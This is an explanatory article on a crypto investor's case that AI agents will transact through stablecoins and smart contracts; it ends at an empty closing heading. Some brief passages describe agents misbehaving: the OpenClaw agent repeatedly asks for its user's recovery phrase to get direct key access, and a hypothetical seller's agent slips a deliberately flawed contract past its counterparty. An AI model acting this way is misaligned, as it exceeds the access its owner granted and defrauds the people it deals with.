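# Haseeb Qureshi's argument that AI agents will pay and contract through crypto

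## Who Haseeb Qureshi is, and the crypto terms his argument uses

Haseeb Qureshi is the managing partner of Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies. In his February 2026 essay *Crypto was not made for humans*, he argued that blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, suit AI agents better than they suit people. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no human approval. Qureshi expects agents to hold crypto wallets, make agreements written as computer programs, and pay in tokens that track the dollar. He also says that most of this is not happening yet, and he has mocked many of the projects that use this prospect to sell tokens.

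### From poker to Dragonfly

Qureshi became a professional poker player at 16, playing mostly online because casinos would not let him in. By 21 he had won almost $2 million and wanted to stop, so he promised a friend $100,000 if he ever played another professional hand (Schwartz, 2026, *Crypto venture firm Dragonfly closes $650 million fourth fund*). He became a software engineer and spent a little over a year at Airbnb fighting payments fraud.

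He left for crypto in 2017. According to Milken Institute's *Haseeb Qureshi*, a short official biography, he was a blockchain engineer at Earn.com, a startup that the exchange Coinbase later bought, then founded a stablecoin company, and then became a general partner at the crypto fund MetaStable. He joined Dragonfly in 2019, when the firm was about a year old, on the condition that it stop investing in other funds, lead more deals and hire a technical team. Fortune's *Dragonfly Capital*, a profile of the firm, calls him its public face. He is a regular on the podcast The Chopping Block and posts frequently on X.

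He also has a financial stake in the argument. Dragonfly manages about $4 billion and invests in stablecoins, payments and decentralized finance, all of which would gain customers if AI agents started using crypto. It announced a new $650 million fund on February 17, 2026, and the essay on his website is dated the next day. *Dragonfly's $650M Fund Signals Narrower Bet on Financial Crypto* (2026) quotes his announcement of the fund, in which he wrote, "Non-financial crypto has failed." The essay names three services that agents might use on their owners' behalf, including Ethena, which issues a dollar token. Schwartz reports that Dragonfly led Ethena's first funding round. Qureshi opens the essay by saying that he runs a crypto fund, but he does not mention the Ethena investment.

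In a July 2026 interview, *MAD Society S1* (2026), Qureshi said that crypto venture capital might one day have a "last vintage", perhaps around 2030, once the important companies exist and leave little room for new ones. That also gives him a longer-term reason to hope for a new class of customer. Still, he does not only talk up his holdings. In *2026 predictions* (2025), which carries a notice that he invests in many of the assets named, he forecast that agents would spend no meaningful money in the coming year.

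### How a payment travels on a blockchain

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben a crypto token worth 20 dollars. Her wallet is software that holds a private key, a secret number too long for anyone to guess. The wallet uses this key to compute an address, which works much like an account number. Ana can show the address to anybody because there is no practical way to calculate the key from it.

To pay Ben, Ana's wallet writes a short message giving his address, the amount and a small fee for the network. It then uses a formula to compute a signature from the message and her private key, which never leaves the wallet. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that the holder of Ana's key approved exactly this message. If someone changes the amount by even a cent, the check fails.

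The signed message goes out to a network of computers, each with its own copy of the ledger. They check that the signature is valid and that Ana's address holds enough to cover the payment. One computer puts the message in a block with other recent payments. The others check the block, and all of them add it to their copies, which now show Ben's balance as 20 dollars higher.

Every block also contains a "hash" of the block before it, a kind of fingerprint that the computers calculate from that block's contents. Altering an old payment would change its block's fingerprint, which would no longer match the one in the next block, and so on up the chain. In his early post *Blockchain*, Qureshi called the result a "slow and somewhat crude distributed database" that resists tampering. The protection depends on most of the network following the rules, and he noted that in the simplest designs at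 least half of the participants must be honest.

Ana didn't need a bank's approval, because the network checks only the signature and the balance. It has no record of who she is and cannot detect a mistyped address. Qureshi gives the example of sending $10 million to North Korea. His bank would never allow it, but the computers that run Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for programs as well as payments, would process it like any other transfer. There is also no help desk that can reverse a payment, so if Ana pays the wrong person, she has to hope that he returns the money.

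Software can use the system too, because the system checks only whether a signature is valid, not who or what produced it. A bank account needs a legal owner, a person or an organisation, but a program can store a private key and produce a valid signature as well as Ana can.

### Stablecoins, smart contracts, DeFi and agents

Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, rise and fall too sharply to be convenient for paying bills. A *stablecoin* is a blockchain token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually one US dollar. The most common kind comes from a company that issues one token for each dollar it takes in and holds the dollars as cash or short-term government debt. If a client in Berlin pays a designer in Lagos 200 USDC, the stablecoin of the American company Circle, the designer has the equivalent of 200 dollars within minutes, and no bank has handled the transfer. However,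 Circle can freeze the tokens at a given address, which gives it some of the control a bank would have. Stablecoins can also fail, as Terra did in 2022. It relied on an algorithm instead of dollar reserves, and when it lost its peg to the dollar, it set off a crash across the crypto industry. The stablecoin market has long since recovered, and Qureshi put its size at $315 billion in July 2026.

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to rules in its code. A startup might put 4,000 tokens into one that releases 1,000 to an employee each year. The payments are automatic, and the company cannot withhold them. The program cannot easily get information from outside the blockchain, however. It can release money on a certain date, but to pay a roofer for mending a roof, it needs someone trusted to report whether the work was done.

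*DeFi*, short for decentralized finance, means lending, trading and saving services run by smart contracts. On Aave, one of the largest, savers deposit stablecoins in a common pool and earn interest. Borrowers take stablecoins out of the pool after locking up another token, such as ether, worth more than the loan. If the price of ether falls too far, the contract lets other users pay off the debt and take the ether at a discount. Borrowers have to lock up so much because no loan officer assesses them.

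An *AI agent* can carry out a task for its user, while a chatbot only replies with advice. In Bankless' *Crypto's Not Made for Humans* (2026), a podcast interview, Qureshi gives the example of a user who tells an agent with access to a wallet to "lower my risk profile". The agent looks through fourteen DeFi services for a safer place to keep the money, chooses one and moves the funds, at first only after the user has approved its plan. Qureshi calls this a self-driving wallet.

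A payment that an agent itself starts and completes is usually called an *agentic payment*. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes programs that pay other programs, often less than a dollar at a time, for a single request for data or a small amount of computing power. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a University of Cambridge analysis, points out that software now carries out financial transactions with no human involved, which the regulators who wrote the rules for crypto had not expected.

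### The promise that code would replace contracts

The idea of a smart contract predates blockchains. *Smart Contracts* (2018), an article on a Fordham law journal's website, traces it to Nick Szabo, a cryptographer and legal philosopher. In 1996 he defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the procedures the parties use to carry them out. Szabo wanted to build contractual clauses into hardware and software. His favourite example was the vending machine, which takes a coin and dispenses a drink without either side having to trust or sue the other.

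Ethereum launched in 2015 and gave programmers a place to try this with real money, and many of them came to believe that code would replace lawyers and courts. Qureshi was among those who spread the idea. He told Bankless that his first blog post about crypto discussed smart contracts replacing the law. His earliest post on the subject appears to be *Blockchain*, from 2017, in which he announced that he had left Airbnb. He began it by inviting readers to imagine making a deal with a stranger they didn't have to trust, and went on to promise an end to problems as large as government corruption. He did not use the words "smart contract" until his next post, from July 2017, where he wrote that smart contracts are like normal ones except that "they don't need lawyers or judges to interpret them". He may have remembered the two posts as one.

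A theft prompted the July post. Many Ethereum users kept their funds in multi-signature wallets, which are smart contracts that pay out only when enough key-holders agree, such as two out of three. A company called Parity made a popular version. A flaw in its code let a stranger rerun the set-up routine on wallets already in use and name himself as the owner. He took more than $31 million from three wallets. A group of well-meaning programmers couldn't reverse the theft or repair the remaining wallets, so they used the same flaw to drain over $150 million from those wallets before he could, and then began returning the money. Experienced developers had written the faulty code, and others had reviewed it at length. Qureshi concluded at the time that programmers should assume any sufficiently complex program contains mistakes, and that nobody should treat Ethereum as a bank yet.

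A year earlier, The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of smart contracts, had run into the same kind of trouble. ITPro's *Hacker makes off with $60 million in cryptocurrency* explains that an attacker found he could trigger the payment process many times within a single contract. The fund's rules happened to lock up the stolen money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. Most of them eventually adopted a new version of the ledger in which the theft had not happened, so a kind of public vote settled a dispute over a contract that was supposed to enforce itself. The Parity thief could spend the stolen money at once, and that loss was not reversed.

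Critics thought episodes like these showed that courts serve a useful purpose. *Smart Contract Bug Results in $31 Million Loss* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on a later theft of about the same size. Schneier wrote that when code is the final authority, the victim of a bug has no recourse. He considered that reason enough never to use smart contracts for anything important.

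Qureshi now accepts much of this where people are concerned. He wrote in the February 2026 essay that smart contracts did not replace legal ones, and Dragonfly itself still wants a legal contract when it invests in a startup. He attributes this to a poor fit between the technology and human society, and he thinks AI agents could fulfill the original promise.

### Qureshi's statements on AI agents

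His main public statements on the subject, in order of date:

- **December 31, 2024:** a thread on X with predictions for 2025, partly about AI agents and the tokens sold around them. Jakobson, in *AI Memecoin Craze Will End in a Year*, gives an account of it.
- **December 29, 2025:** predictions for 2026, including some on automated wallets and on payments between agents.
- **February 18, 2026:** the essay on why crypto suits machines, which he first posted on X.
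- **Late February 2026:** a debate with Arjun Sethi, co-chief executive of the crypto exchange Kraken, at the NEARCON conference. The subject, according to MEXC's *Kraken’s co-CEO could trust AI with 100% of his crypto* (2026), was how soon people can trust agents with real money.
- **March 2, 2026:** the interview with Bankless, on agents as users of crypto, on shopping by agent, and on agents that try to earn their own keep.
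- **March 25, 2026:** a post on X about how far off agentic payments are, which Live Bitcoin News reproduced in part.

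## A contract between two AI agents: why Qureshi says crypto suits machines

Qureshi begins the February 2026 essay with Dragonfly's preference for legal contracts. The firm and the startups it invests in all have engineers who can write and check a smart contract. Even when they use one to hand over tokens in instalments, they usually sign a legal contract as well. He writes that a judge "will do a reasonable thing" if something goes wrong with the legal contract, and he does not expect the same of Ethereum's software.

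After a decade in crypto, Qureshi is still scared when he signs a large transaction, though a large bank wire rarely worries him. One danger is address poisoning. A thief creates an address that begins and ends with the same characters as one the victim often pays, gets it into the victim's payment history, and waits for the victim to copy the wrong one. Users know they should compare every character, but they don't. Qureshi used to blame them for this, but he now thinks humans were the wrong users for crypto.

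Qureshi told Bankless that people find the law more predictable than smart contracts only because they are bad at reading code. An AI agent doesn't get tired or lazy, he argues, and it would see the law differently. If one party is in California and the other in New York, they may first have to fight over where to hold the case. The court may strike out some clauses, the judge and jury depend on chance, and a ruling can take years. But a smart contract gives the same result every time from the same starting point. Two agents could negotiate the terms, check the code and commit their owners' money in a few minutes, while the owners are asleep.

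The last step in Qureshi's argument is that the traditional financial system recognises only people, businesses and governments as owners of money, while crypto has no such rule. Someone could let an agent use their bank account, but Qureshi asks who would be liable for what it did, and how the bank would check it for money laundering. He thinks the law is unprepared for such questions.

### An example: selling a dataset

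Suppose a crop insurer's agent wants ten years of temperature readings from 2,000 weather stations, and another company's agent offers the readings for 300 USDC. Whichever agent goes first, by paying or by sending the readings, may get nothing in return.

Code can solve this problem. The seller's agent encrypts the file and sends the scrambled copy, along with a hash of the key that unlocks it. It adds a mathematical proof that this key will produce a file whose own hash matches the one listed in a public catalogue. The proof reveals neither the key nor the file. The buyer's agent checks the proof and puts 300 USDC into a smart contract with two rules:

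- If the seller's agent submits the right key before noon on Friday, the contract pays the seller.
- If it does not, the buyer can take the money back.

The seller can collect the money only by publishing the key on the blockchain, where anyone, including the buyer, can read it. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge contingent payment.

Before committing any money, the buyer's agent can check the contract in the two ways Qureshi mentions. Static analysis searches the code for mistakes without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program obeys a stated rule, whatever input it receives. Here the rule might be that the money can go only to the seller, after the contract receives a correct key, or back to the buyer, after the deadline.

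The seller could lose even if the proof is correct. Suppose its agent sends the key one minute before the noon deadline, when the network is busy. Others, including the buyer, can read the key while the message waits for a place in a block. If the message gets in after noon, the contract rejects it, and the buyer has the key and can also reclaim the 300 USDC. The program would have done what the agents verified, but they had not verified that it would accept a key sent before the deadline.

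Code is much less useful for judging whether the data are good. A contract could require a certain number of rows and reject a temperature of 400 degrees, but it could not detect invented readings or verify that the seller had the right to sell the data. A dishonest seller could read the contract's tests and produce a file that passes them.

The buyer's agent could ask for a random sample of rows and compare them with readings it already has. The agents could also name a third party to rule on complaints and report the verdict to the contract. That might take minutes instead of months, but both sides would have to trust the third party's judgment and would again face some of the uncertainty that Qureshi dislikes in courts.

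But hardly anyone would sue a foreign company over 300 dollars. Qureshi's argument is strongest for small deals between strangers, where the realistic alternative to a smart contract is often no enforcement at all. It is weaker for deals as large as Dragonfly's own investments, where going to court is worth the expense.

### How well agents can check a contract

Qureshi writes that an agent can audit a contract in seconds. On Bankless he pointed to two pieces of research on AI and smart contracts. One was EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released on February 18, 2026, the same date as his essay. The test uses 117 flaws, most of them from public competitions in which people search code for mistakes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). AI agents had to find the flaws, repair them, or use them to steal funds on a private copy of a blockchain.

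The best agent scored 71.0% on stealing, up from 33.3% for a model about six months older. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the best agent found only 45.6% of the flaws. That score matters more to an agent about to accept a contract, since a single missed flaw can cost it all the money.

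The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" in the test could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI notes that the test leaves out behaviour that depends on precise timing, which would exclude the missed deadline in the dataset sale.

Peng and colleagues repeated the work with more combinations of models and supporting software, and the best combination found 47.5% of the flaws. They then tested the agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models were released, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The best agent spotted 65% of those flaws, but no agent completed a profitable theft in any of 110 attempts. The agents were reliable on well-known types of mistake and weaker when they had to understand how a particular service worked. Labs have released much stronger models since the ones tested, which date from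 February 2026, so today's agents probably do better.

Qureshi's other example was a study from Anthropic. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, and each model found two previously unknown flaws. With GPT-5, the search cost an average of $1.22 per contract. One of the flawed contracts collected trading fees for whoever had created a token. If the creator hadn't named anyone to receive the fees, any stranger could claim them. The code ran as written, but its programmer had not allowed for an empty field. The study also describes how an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a crypto trading service, in November 2025 by exploiting code that rounded in the wrong direction.

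Better models won't necessarily make a deal between two agents safer, because both sides can use them. In the dataset sale, the seller's agent could knowingly propose a flawed contract and, if the buyer's agent missed the flaw, use it to take the money. A judge could order the seller to return the money, but the blockchain would process the theft as a valid transaction. Only someone who understands all of the code can predict what it will do.

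Qureshi accepts that agents make mistakes. He told Bankless about one that had launched its own joke token and meant to send about $300 to a man begging for money, but sent him $40,000. He expects training to bring the error rate close to zero, but he also expects people to trust agents with their life savings before then. He considers occasional errors a normal cost of business, like the mistakes of human employees.

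### Who owns the money and who is liable

One objection is that most agents work for somebody, so they don't need money of their own. Ryan Sean Adams, a host of Bankless, made a similar point, saying that if he is the agent's boss, he will still prefer a legal document and his credit card, regardless of what would suit the agent. Qureshi answered that for some time, most consumers will use agents from the large AI companies and approve each purchase themselves, while enthusiasts will run their own agents, give them stablecoins and accept the losses.

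The law also covers contracts between programs more fully than the essay implies. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, two programs can form a binding contract for their owners even if no person has looked at the terms.

Courts have dealt with such contracts too. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore, caused trading programs to swap ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2, the company whose program had profited, sued for breach of contract and won. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The court could therefore judge a deal between machines, but it did not rule until 2020, almost three years after the trades, which supports Qureshi's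 complaint about delay.

An agent might get a legal identity of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015, in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, that American law may allow a program to control a company that has no human members. Such a company could in principle own money, but it would still have to persuade a bank to open an account, and banks normally want to know which people own or control a company.

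Harder questions remain, such as who should pay when a stranger tricks an agent into making a transfer. Qureshi writes that "Crypto asks no such questions". This is true of the software, but the authorities can still ask the agent's owner. An American whose agent pays someone under US sanctions may be breaking the law whether the money travels through a bank or a blockchain.

His more practical answer is to limit what an agent can access. On Bankless he warned against letting it log in with its owner's Google account, where it could do many kinds of damage. He would give it a separate wallet with a small sum and clear rules about what it may do. That is sensible, though a bank could offer much the same protection with a prepaid card.

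### Why agents are not already using crypto

Qureshi also thinks crypto suits AI because it can be used through text. Language models learned mostly from text, and he thinks they are still best at working with it. To use an ordinary website, a model may have to work from a picture of the screen, cut into small patches by software, and decide where to click. Crypto began with typed commands. Ethereum's first users sent money by typing the exact amount into a command line, long before anyone built apps with buttons. He says that typing these commands was awkward for people but is convenient for a model.

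Adams gave an example from the programmer Austin Griffith, who asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to make payments by clicking through a popular wallet app. The agent kept suggesting that it would be faster to take Griffith's secret recovery phrase, store the private keys on the computer and write code to send the payments directly. That probably would have been faster, but anyone who broke into the computer could then have taken everything in the wallet. Text interfaces also aren't unique to crypto, since banks and card companies can let software send them written instructions.

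Qureshi says that models are not already experts at using crypto, despite its convenience for them, because the labs have not trained them for it. He compares this to chess, which he said Claude Opus 4.6 played badly because its developers had no reason to make it good. Crypto tasks would be easy to practise, because a computer can simulate a blockchain and check whether the model did what it was asked. He thinks the labs have stayed away partly because they find crypto embarrassing, but mostly because they fear liability. If a lab advertised that its model could manage people's crypto, the model would eventually lose someone a fortune, and no disclaimer would protect the lab from the outcry. This is his guess, and he cited no one at a lab who had said so.

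Qureshi took EVMbench as a hint that OpenAI was starting to train its models on blockchain tasks, but OpenAI's announcement does not support that. In it, OpenAI describes EVMbench as a way to measure security risks and encourage better defences, and does not mention teaching models to manage users' wallets. The announcement does give some support to his argument that agents will pay through crypto. The test includes code from Tempo, a blockchain for stablecoin payments, and OpenAI says it expects such payments by agents to grow.

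Later events fit his view of the labs' caution better than his hopes for crypto. In November, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that its agents could make purchases with the user's bank card, subject to a security check each time. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company wants to let users delegate more over time. Coinbase, a crypto company, went further with crypto. In June, it introduced a product that lets AI assistants trade crypto and transfer money, according to Riley (2026) in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*.

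### The self-driving wallet

Qureshi expects most people to use crypto through self-driving wallets. He compares today's users to bank customers who have to write the messages that banks send each other. He thinks that in ten years, people will be as shocked that anyone approved crypto transactions by hand as that humans once drove cars.

His example is a saver who expects interest rates to rise and wants to move from risky DeFi into plain lending on Aave. She has "looped" a deposit, which means borrowing against it, depositing the borrowed money, and borrowing again. Suppose she starts with $10,000 in stablecoins and can borrow 70% of each deposit. She borrows $7,000 and deposits it, then borrows $4,900 and deposits that. She earns interest on $21,900 and owes $11,900. If deposits pay 5% and loans cost 4%, she makes about $619 a year instead of $500. But if loan rates rise to 6%, she makes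 only $381, and a fall in the value of the tokens she deposited could cost her much more.

To get out, she has to reverse the steps in the right order. She withdraws $4,900 and repays that loan, withdraws $7,000 and repays the other, and only then moves her original $10,000. If she tries to withdraw too much at once, the transaction will fail. An agent could work out the whole sequence for her. Qureshi expects owners to stop approving such plans eventually, because their approval would add nothing.

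Qureshi thinks AI agents would change how DeFi services compete. A person compares perhaps three to five services, or goes straight to the biggest, and stays out of habit. An agent could compare dozens every day and would ignore branding. Well-known services would find it harder to keep customers who could get a better rate elsewhere, and most of the benefit would go to savers. Qureshi admits this makes his own job harder. When someone asked him what to buy if agents take up crypto, he said he didn't know, and that there may not be much to invest in beyond crypto as a whole.

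The big services may keep more of their advantage than Qureshi suggests, at least with cautious savers. OpenAI points out that heavily used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to attack, so an agent told to keep money safe would have good reason to choose a large, old service over a new one with a slightly better rate. There is also a new risk that, if millions of savers rely on the same few models, their agents could all leave a service in the same hour. Even a sound lender cannot repay everyone at once while its money is out on loan.

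### If the signatures are no longer safe

All of this depends on digital signatures, which are safe only while nobody can calculate a private key from public information. Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve cryptography to prevent this, as does much of the internet. Anyone who found a practical way to recover the keys could sign payments from other people's wallets, and the network would accept them.

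In early December 2026, Qureshi said the evidence leaned towards AI having weakened this kind of cryptography. EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years* (2026) reports that he thought the problem might not be fatal, but that crypto might have to replace its signatures within months. He had changed his mind partly because the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake was confident that elliptic curves were affected, and partly because of the odds on Polymarket, a betting site, though neither is direct evidence of a flaw.

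The labs have confirmed only part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected systems. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

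Qureshi thinks AI could help with the technical side of such a move for blockchains, by replacing the signature code and checking that everything else still works. He expects getting people to agree quickly to be harder. A bank can order its staff to update its systems, but nobody is in charge of a blockchain. Qureshi counts this as a strength when he writes that no one can turn crypto off. A blockchain's users would have to adopt new software together, as Ethereum's did after the theft from The DAO, and then move their money to new addresses. A self-driving wallet could move its owner's money overnight. But nobody can move coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, so users would also have to decide whether to freeze those coins or leave them for the first thief who can work out the keys.

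## A purchase made by an AI agent: bank cards or stablecoins

Most people who let an agent spend money will want it to buy ordinary things from shops. In the example Qureshi gave Bankless, OpenClaw orders a rug while its owner is asleep. When the rug arrives, she decides it isn't the kind she wanted and asks for a refund.

Say the rug cost $200 and the agent paid with her Visa card. She complains to the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts her complaint, it takes the $200 back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop and usually adds a fee. The shop can contest this reversal, called a chargeback, with evidence such as a delivery record. Card rules allow only certain complaints, mainly that a stranger used the card or that the goods never came, were broken or were not as described, so she can't dispute the charge just because she dislikes the rug.

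Her best argument is that she never ordered the rug. American law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50 when someone uses the card without authority. But someone who sends an assistant shopping with their card has normally given him authority, even if he buys the wrong thing. A bank could reasonably say the same of an agent, and she would then have to pay for the rug unless the shop agreed to take it back. If the bank treated the order as fraud, the shop could lose the money even though it had sent what the agent ordered.

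Qureshi thinks Visa would refuse such claims. After enough of them, he expects it to block agents' purchases unless the owner passes 3-D Secure, an online check in which the cardholder's bank asks for something like a code or a fingerprint. Passing shows that the cardholder approved the payment, though Qureshi describes it as proving to Visa that the buyer is human. After that, her bank usually bears the loss from a fraud claim instead of the shop. The agent could not finish the purchase while its owner slept.

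If the agent pays 200 USDC from a wallet, the shop has the money within seconds and no bank can take it back. Nobody has to decide whether the agent had authority, because the owner bears the loss either way. She may still have legal rights. In the European Union, for example, shoppers can return most goods bought online within 14 days, however they paid, but they depend on the shop to send the refund. The owner also gives up chargebacks, which protect buyers against dishonest sellers. If the rug never arrives, she has lost her money even though her agent did nothing wrong.

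Visa has since said that it would approach a case like this as it would any other dispute. According to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026), its product chief, Jack Forestell, said in June that it would ask whether the customer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He admitted that the answer to both might be yes and that something could still have gone wrong in between. For example, the owner might ask for a blue wool rug and the agent might order a brown polyester one, which the shop then delivers. Visa plans to record more data about each agent purchase to prevent this. Better records would help to show whose mistake it was, but someone would still have to pay for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* listed who would pay among the questions Visa and OpenAI had left open.

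Spending limits don't settle it either. Wagman (2026) distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* The owner of the rug may have allowed her agent to spend $200 without agreeing to accept whichever rug it chose.

### Qureshi's two tracks

Qureshi described a "two-track world" in which consumers approve each purchase and enthusiasts let their agents spend freely. On the consumers' track, ChatGPT might show a user rugs from online shops, but she would have to press a button before it charged her card. Qureshi thought OpenAI would keep requiring this approval for "probably like five years at least", because of the liability.

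The other track is for tinkerers who run their own agents and people who try to automate whole businesses. Their agents would buy software, hire freelancers and pay one another in stablecoins, without 3-D Secure or chargebacks. Qureshi said this group was tiny. He estimated that only about 1% of people who had used a chatbot had ever paid for one, and that OpenClaw's users were a small part of that 1%.

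He still thinks the tinkerers matter, because crypto grew through people like them. In 2017, Coinbase let its customers trade only about four cryptocurrencies, and anyone who wanted something more unusual had to use riskier services directly on a blockchain. Years later, once those services seemed safe enough, Coinbase offered many of them in its own app. Qureshi expects AI companies to follow their tinkerers in the same way.

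But the big labs could give their agents the same freedom as the hobbyists' agents without using crypto. OpenAI might one day let an agent shop all night and still have it pay by card. Ryan Sean Adams of Bankless similarly worried that crypto might not benefit if the big labs turned the hobbyists' ideas into safe, closed products.

Qureshi answered in part that most stablecoin users live outside the United States. An American with a good credit card gives up reward points and dispute rights by paying in stablecoins. Someone in Asia or Latin America may have less to give up and may already keep savings in digital dollars. Qureshi conceded that Amazon does not take stablecoins, but pointed out that customers abroad can get a card from a company such as Rain that draws on a stablecoin balance. PYMNTS's *Stripe to Extend Stablecoin Cards to 100 Countries by Year End* (2026) reports that the payments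 company Stripe plans to offer its own stablecoin cards in over 100 countries.

A card funded with stablecoins weakens the case for two separate tracks, though. The shopper spends stablecoins, but the shop receives an ordinary card payment, with the usual fees and dispute rules. An agent in Buenos Aires that buys a rug this way uses both systems at once.

Qureshi attributes the recent growth of stablecoins to human uses, such as payments between businesses and saving in dollars, rather than to agents. In a March 2026 Forbes article, which also appears on QOSHE as *Why Crypto Is Obsessed With AI Agents*, he said agents might well create a stream of tiny payments for data and computing power, but that these would matter to the wider economy only in enormous numbers.

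### How an agent pays through x402

Many of those tiny payments use x402, an open standard from Coinbase. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Suppose an agent wants a detailed weather forecast that costs 25 cents:

1. The agent asks the forecaster's server for the forecast, much as a browser asks for a web page.
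2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent checks the price against its owner's limits. Its wallet then signs a message allowing a transfer of exactly 0.25 USDC to that address before a deadline.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed message attached.
5. The server, or a payment service acting for it, checks the signature and the balance and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
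6. The server sends the forecast.

This usually takes a few seconds, and the agent needs no account with the forecaster. Normally a developer has to register with each service, enter a card number and get an API key, a kind of password for software. Erik Reppel, who created x402, says in the Forbes article that setting up OpenClaw could take ten such keys, and that a wallet can replace them all. However, x402 doesn't check the forecast, and if the seller sends an old one, the agent can't reverse the payment.

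### Card fees on small purchases

The usual argument for paying in stablecoins is cost. Card processors often charge a fixed fee of about 30 cents per payment, plus a percentage. At 2.9%, a common rate for American online shops, the fee on a 25-cent forecast is 30.7 cents, so the forecaster loses almost 6 cents on every sale. The forecaster would break even at a price of about 31 cents. This is a problem for x402's customers, since most of their payments are between 20 and 40 cents.

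Sellers found ways around it long before crypto. They can add up a customer's purchases and charge the card once a month, or sell credit in advance, as AI companies often do with access to their models. The same fee then covers many forecasts:

| How the agent's owner pays | Total card fee | Fee per 25-cent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One card payment per forecast | 30.7 cents | 30.7 cents |
| $20 of credit in advance, for 80 forecasts | 88 cents | 1.1 cents |
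| One monthly bill of $50, for 200 forecasts | $1.75 | 0.9 cents |

For an agent that uses the same few services every day, this solves nearly the whole problem. It works badly for an agent that buys one forecast from each of 80 strangers. That agent would have to open 80 accounts and leave unused credit in most of them, or find 80 sellers willing to bill it later. A middleman could take one card payment from the owner and divide the money among the sellers, but every seller would have to sign up with it. x402's advantage is therefore greatest when an agent deals with many sellers it may never use again.

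Blockchains charge fees too, and even a small fee is too much if the purchase costs a tenth of a cent. Someone has to absorb the fee or combine the payments. Circle now offers agents a fee-free service for sending fractions of a cent in USDC.

On larger purchases, the percentage fee matters much more than the fixed fee. The shop pays $6.10 on a $200 rug. A human shopper rarely notices the fee, and her card may reward her for using it. If the shop offered $4 off for paying in stablecoins, an agent told to find the lowest price would probably take the discount. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini imagined agents avoiding card fees on a large scale. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reports that shares in Visa, Mastercard and American Express fell by as much as 5% in a day, though the selloff soon faded. An agent that took the discount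 would also give up its owner's right to a chargeback, so a sensible agent would ask her first.

### The dispute over whether agents need crypto

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, gives the simplest argument for crypto. He wrote on X in March that agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet", and that they would very soon make more transactions than humans. His company built x402, so he stands to gain if agents pay with crypto. His argument also doesn't apply to an agent that shops for someone, because that agent can use its owner's account.

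Hunter Horsley, who runs the crypto investment firm Bitwise, argues that owners will give agents stablecoins to avoid handing software access to their credit cards, according to Particle.news' *At NEARCON 2026, Crypto Leaders Split*. This was a fair concern when an agent needed the actual card number, but card companies can now give the agent a substitute number with limits on its use. *Bitwise CEO says AI Is ‘Unstoppable freight train’ for Crypto* reports that Horsley also expects agents to choose crypto for confidential payments. Agents would need special privacy tools for this, since anyone can look up a normal payment on a public blockchain.

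Diogo Monica, a partner at the crypto investor Haun Ventures, disagreed with Horsley at the same conference, against his own firm's apparent interest. He argued that a superintelligent agent could surely use the existing card networks. This is a good reply to the claim that agents *need* crypto, but a weaker one to Qureshi, who mostly argues that crypto would suit them better. Intelligence alone won't reduce a 30-cent fee or persuade a bank to accept a customer.

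Trace Cohen, an investor at Six Point Ventures, told Forbes it was absurd to think Visa and Mastercard would stop mattering. He said their technology works and they are more likely to buy or absorb promising rivals than to lose to them. He made an exception for countries where many banks are small and less trustworthy, and Qureshi makes a similar point about users abroad.

Olivia Chow, who advises payments companies, raised the objection most relevant to the rug purchase. She said that Visa and Mastercard are good at writing rules for everything that can go wrong, including who is responsible and when. Stablecoins have no such rules for ordinary people who never agreed to take the risk themselves, and she does not expect mainstream use until that changes. Qureshi would accept most of this, since he puts ordinary shoppers on the card track. They disagree more about the future, as he expects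 the stablecoin track to grow with automated businesses, while Chow thinks agents could strengthen the card networks because the networks would also help shoppers find things to buy.

### What the companies had built by late 2026

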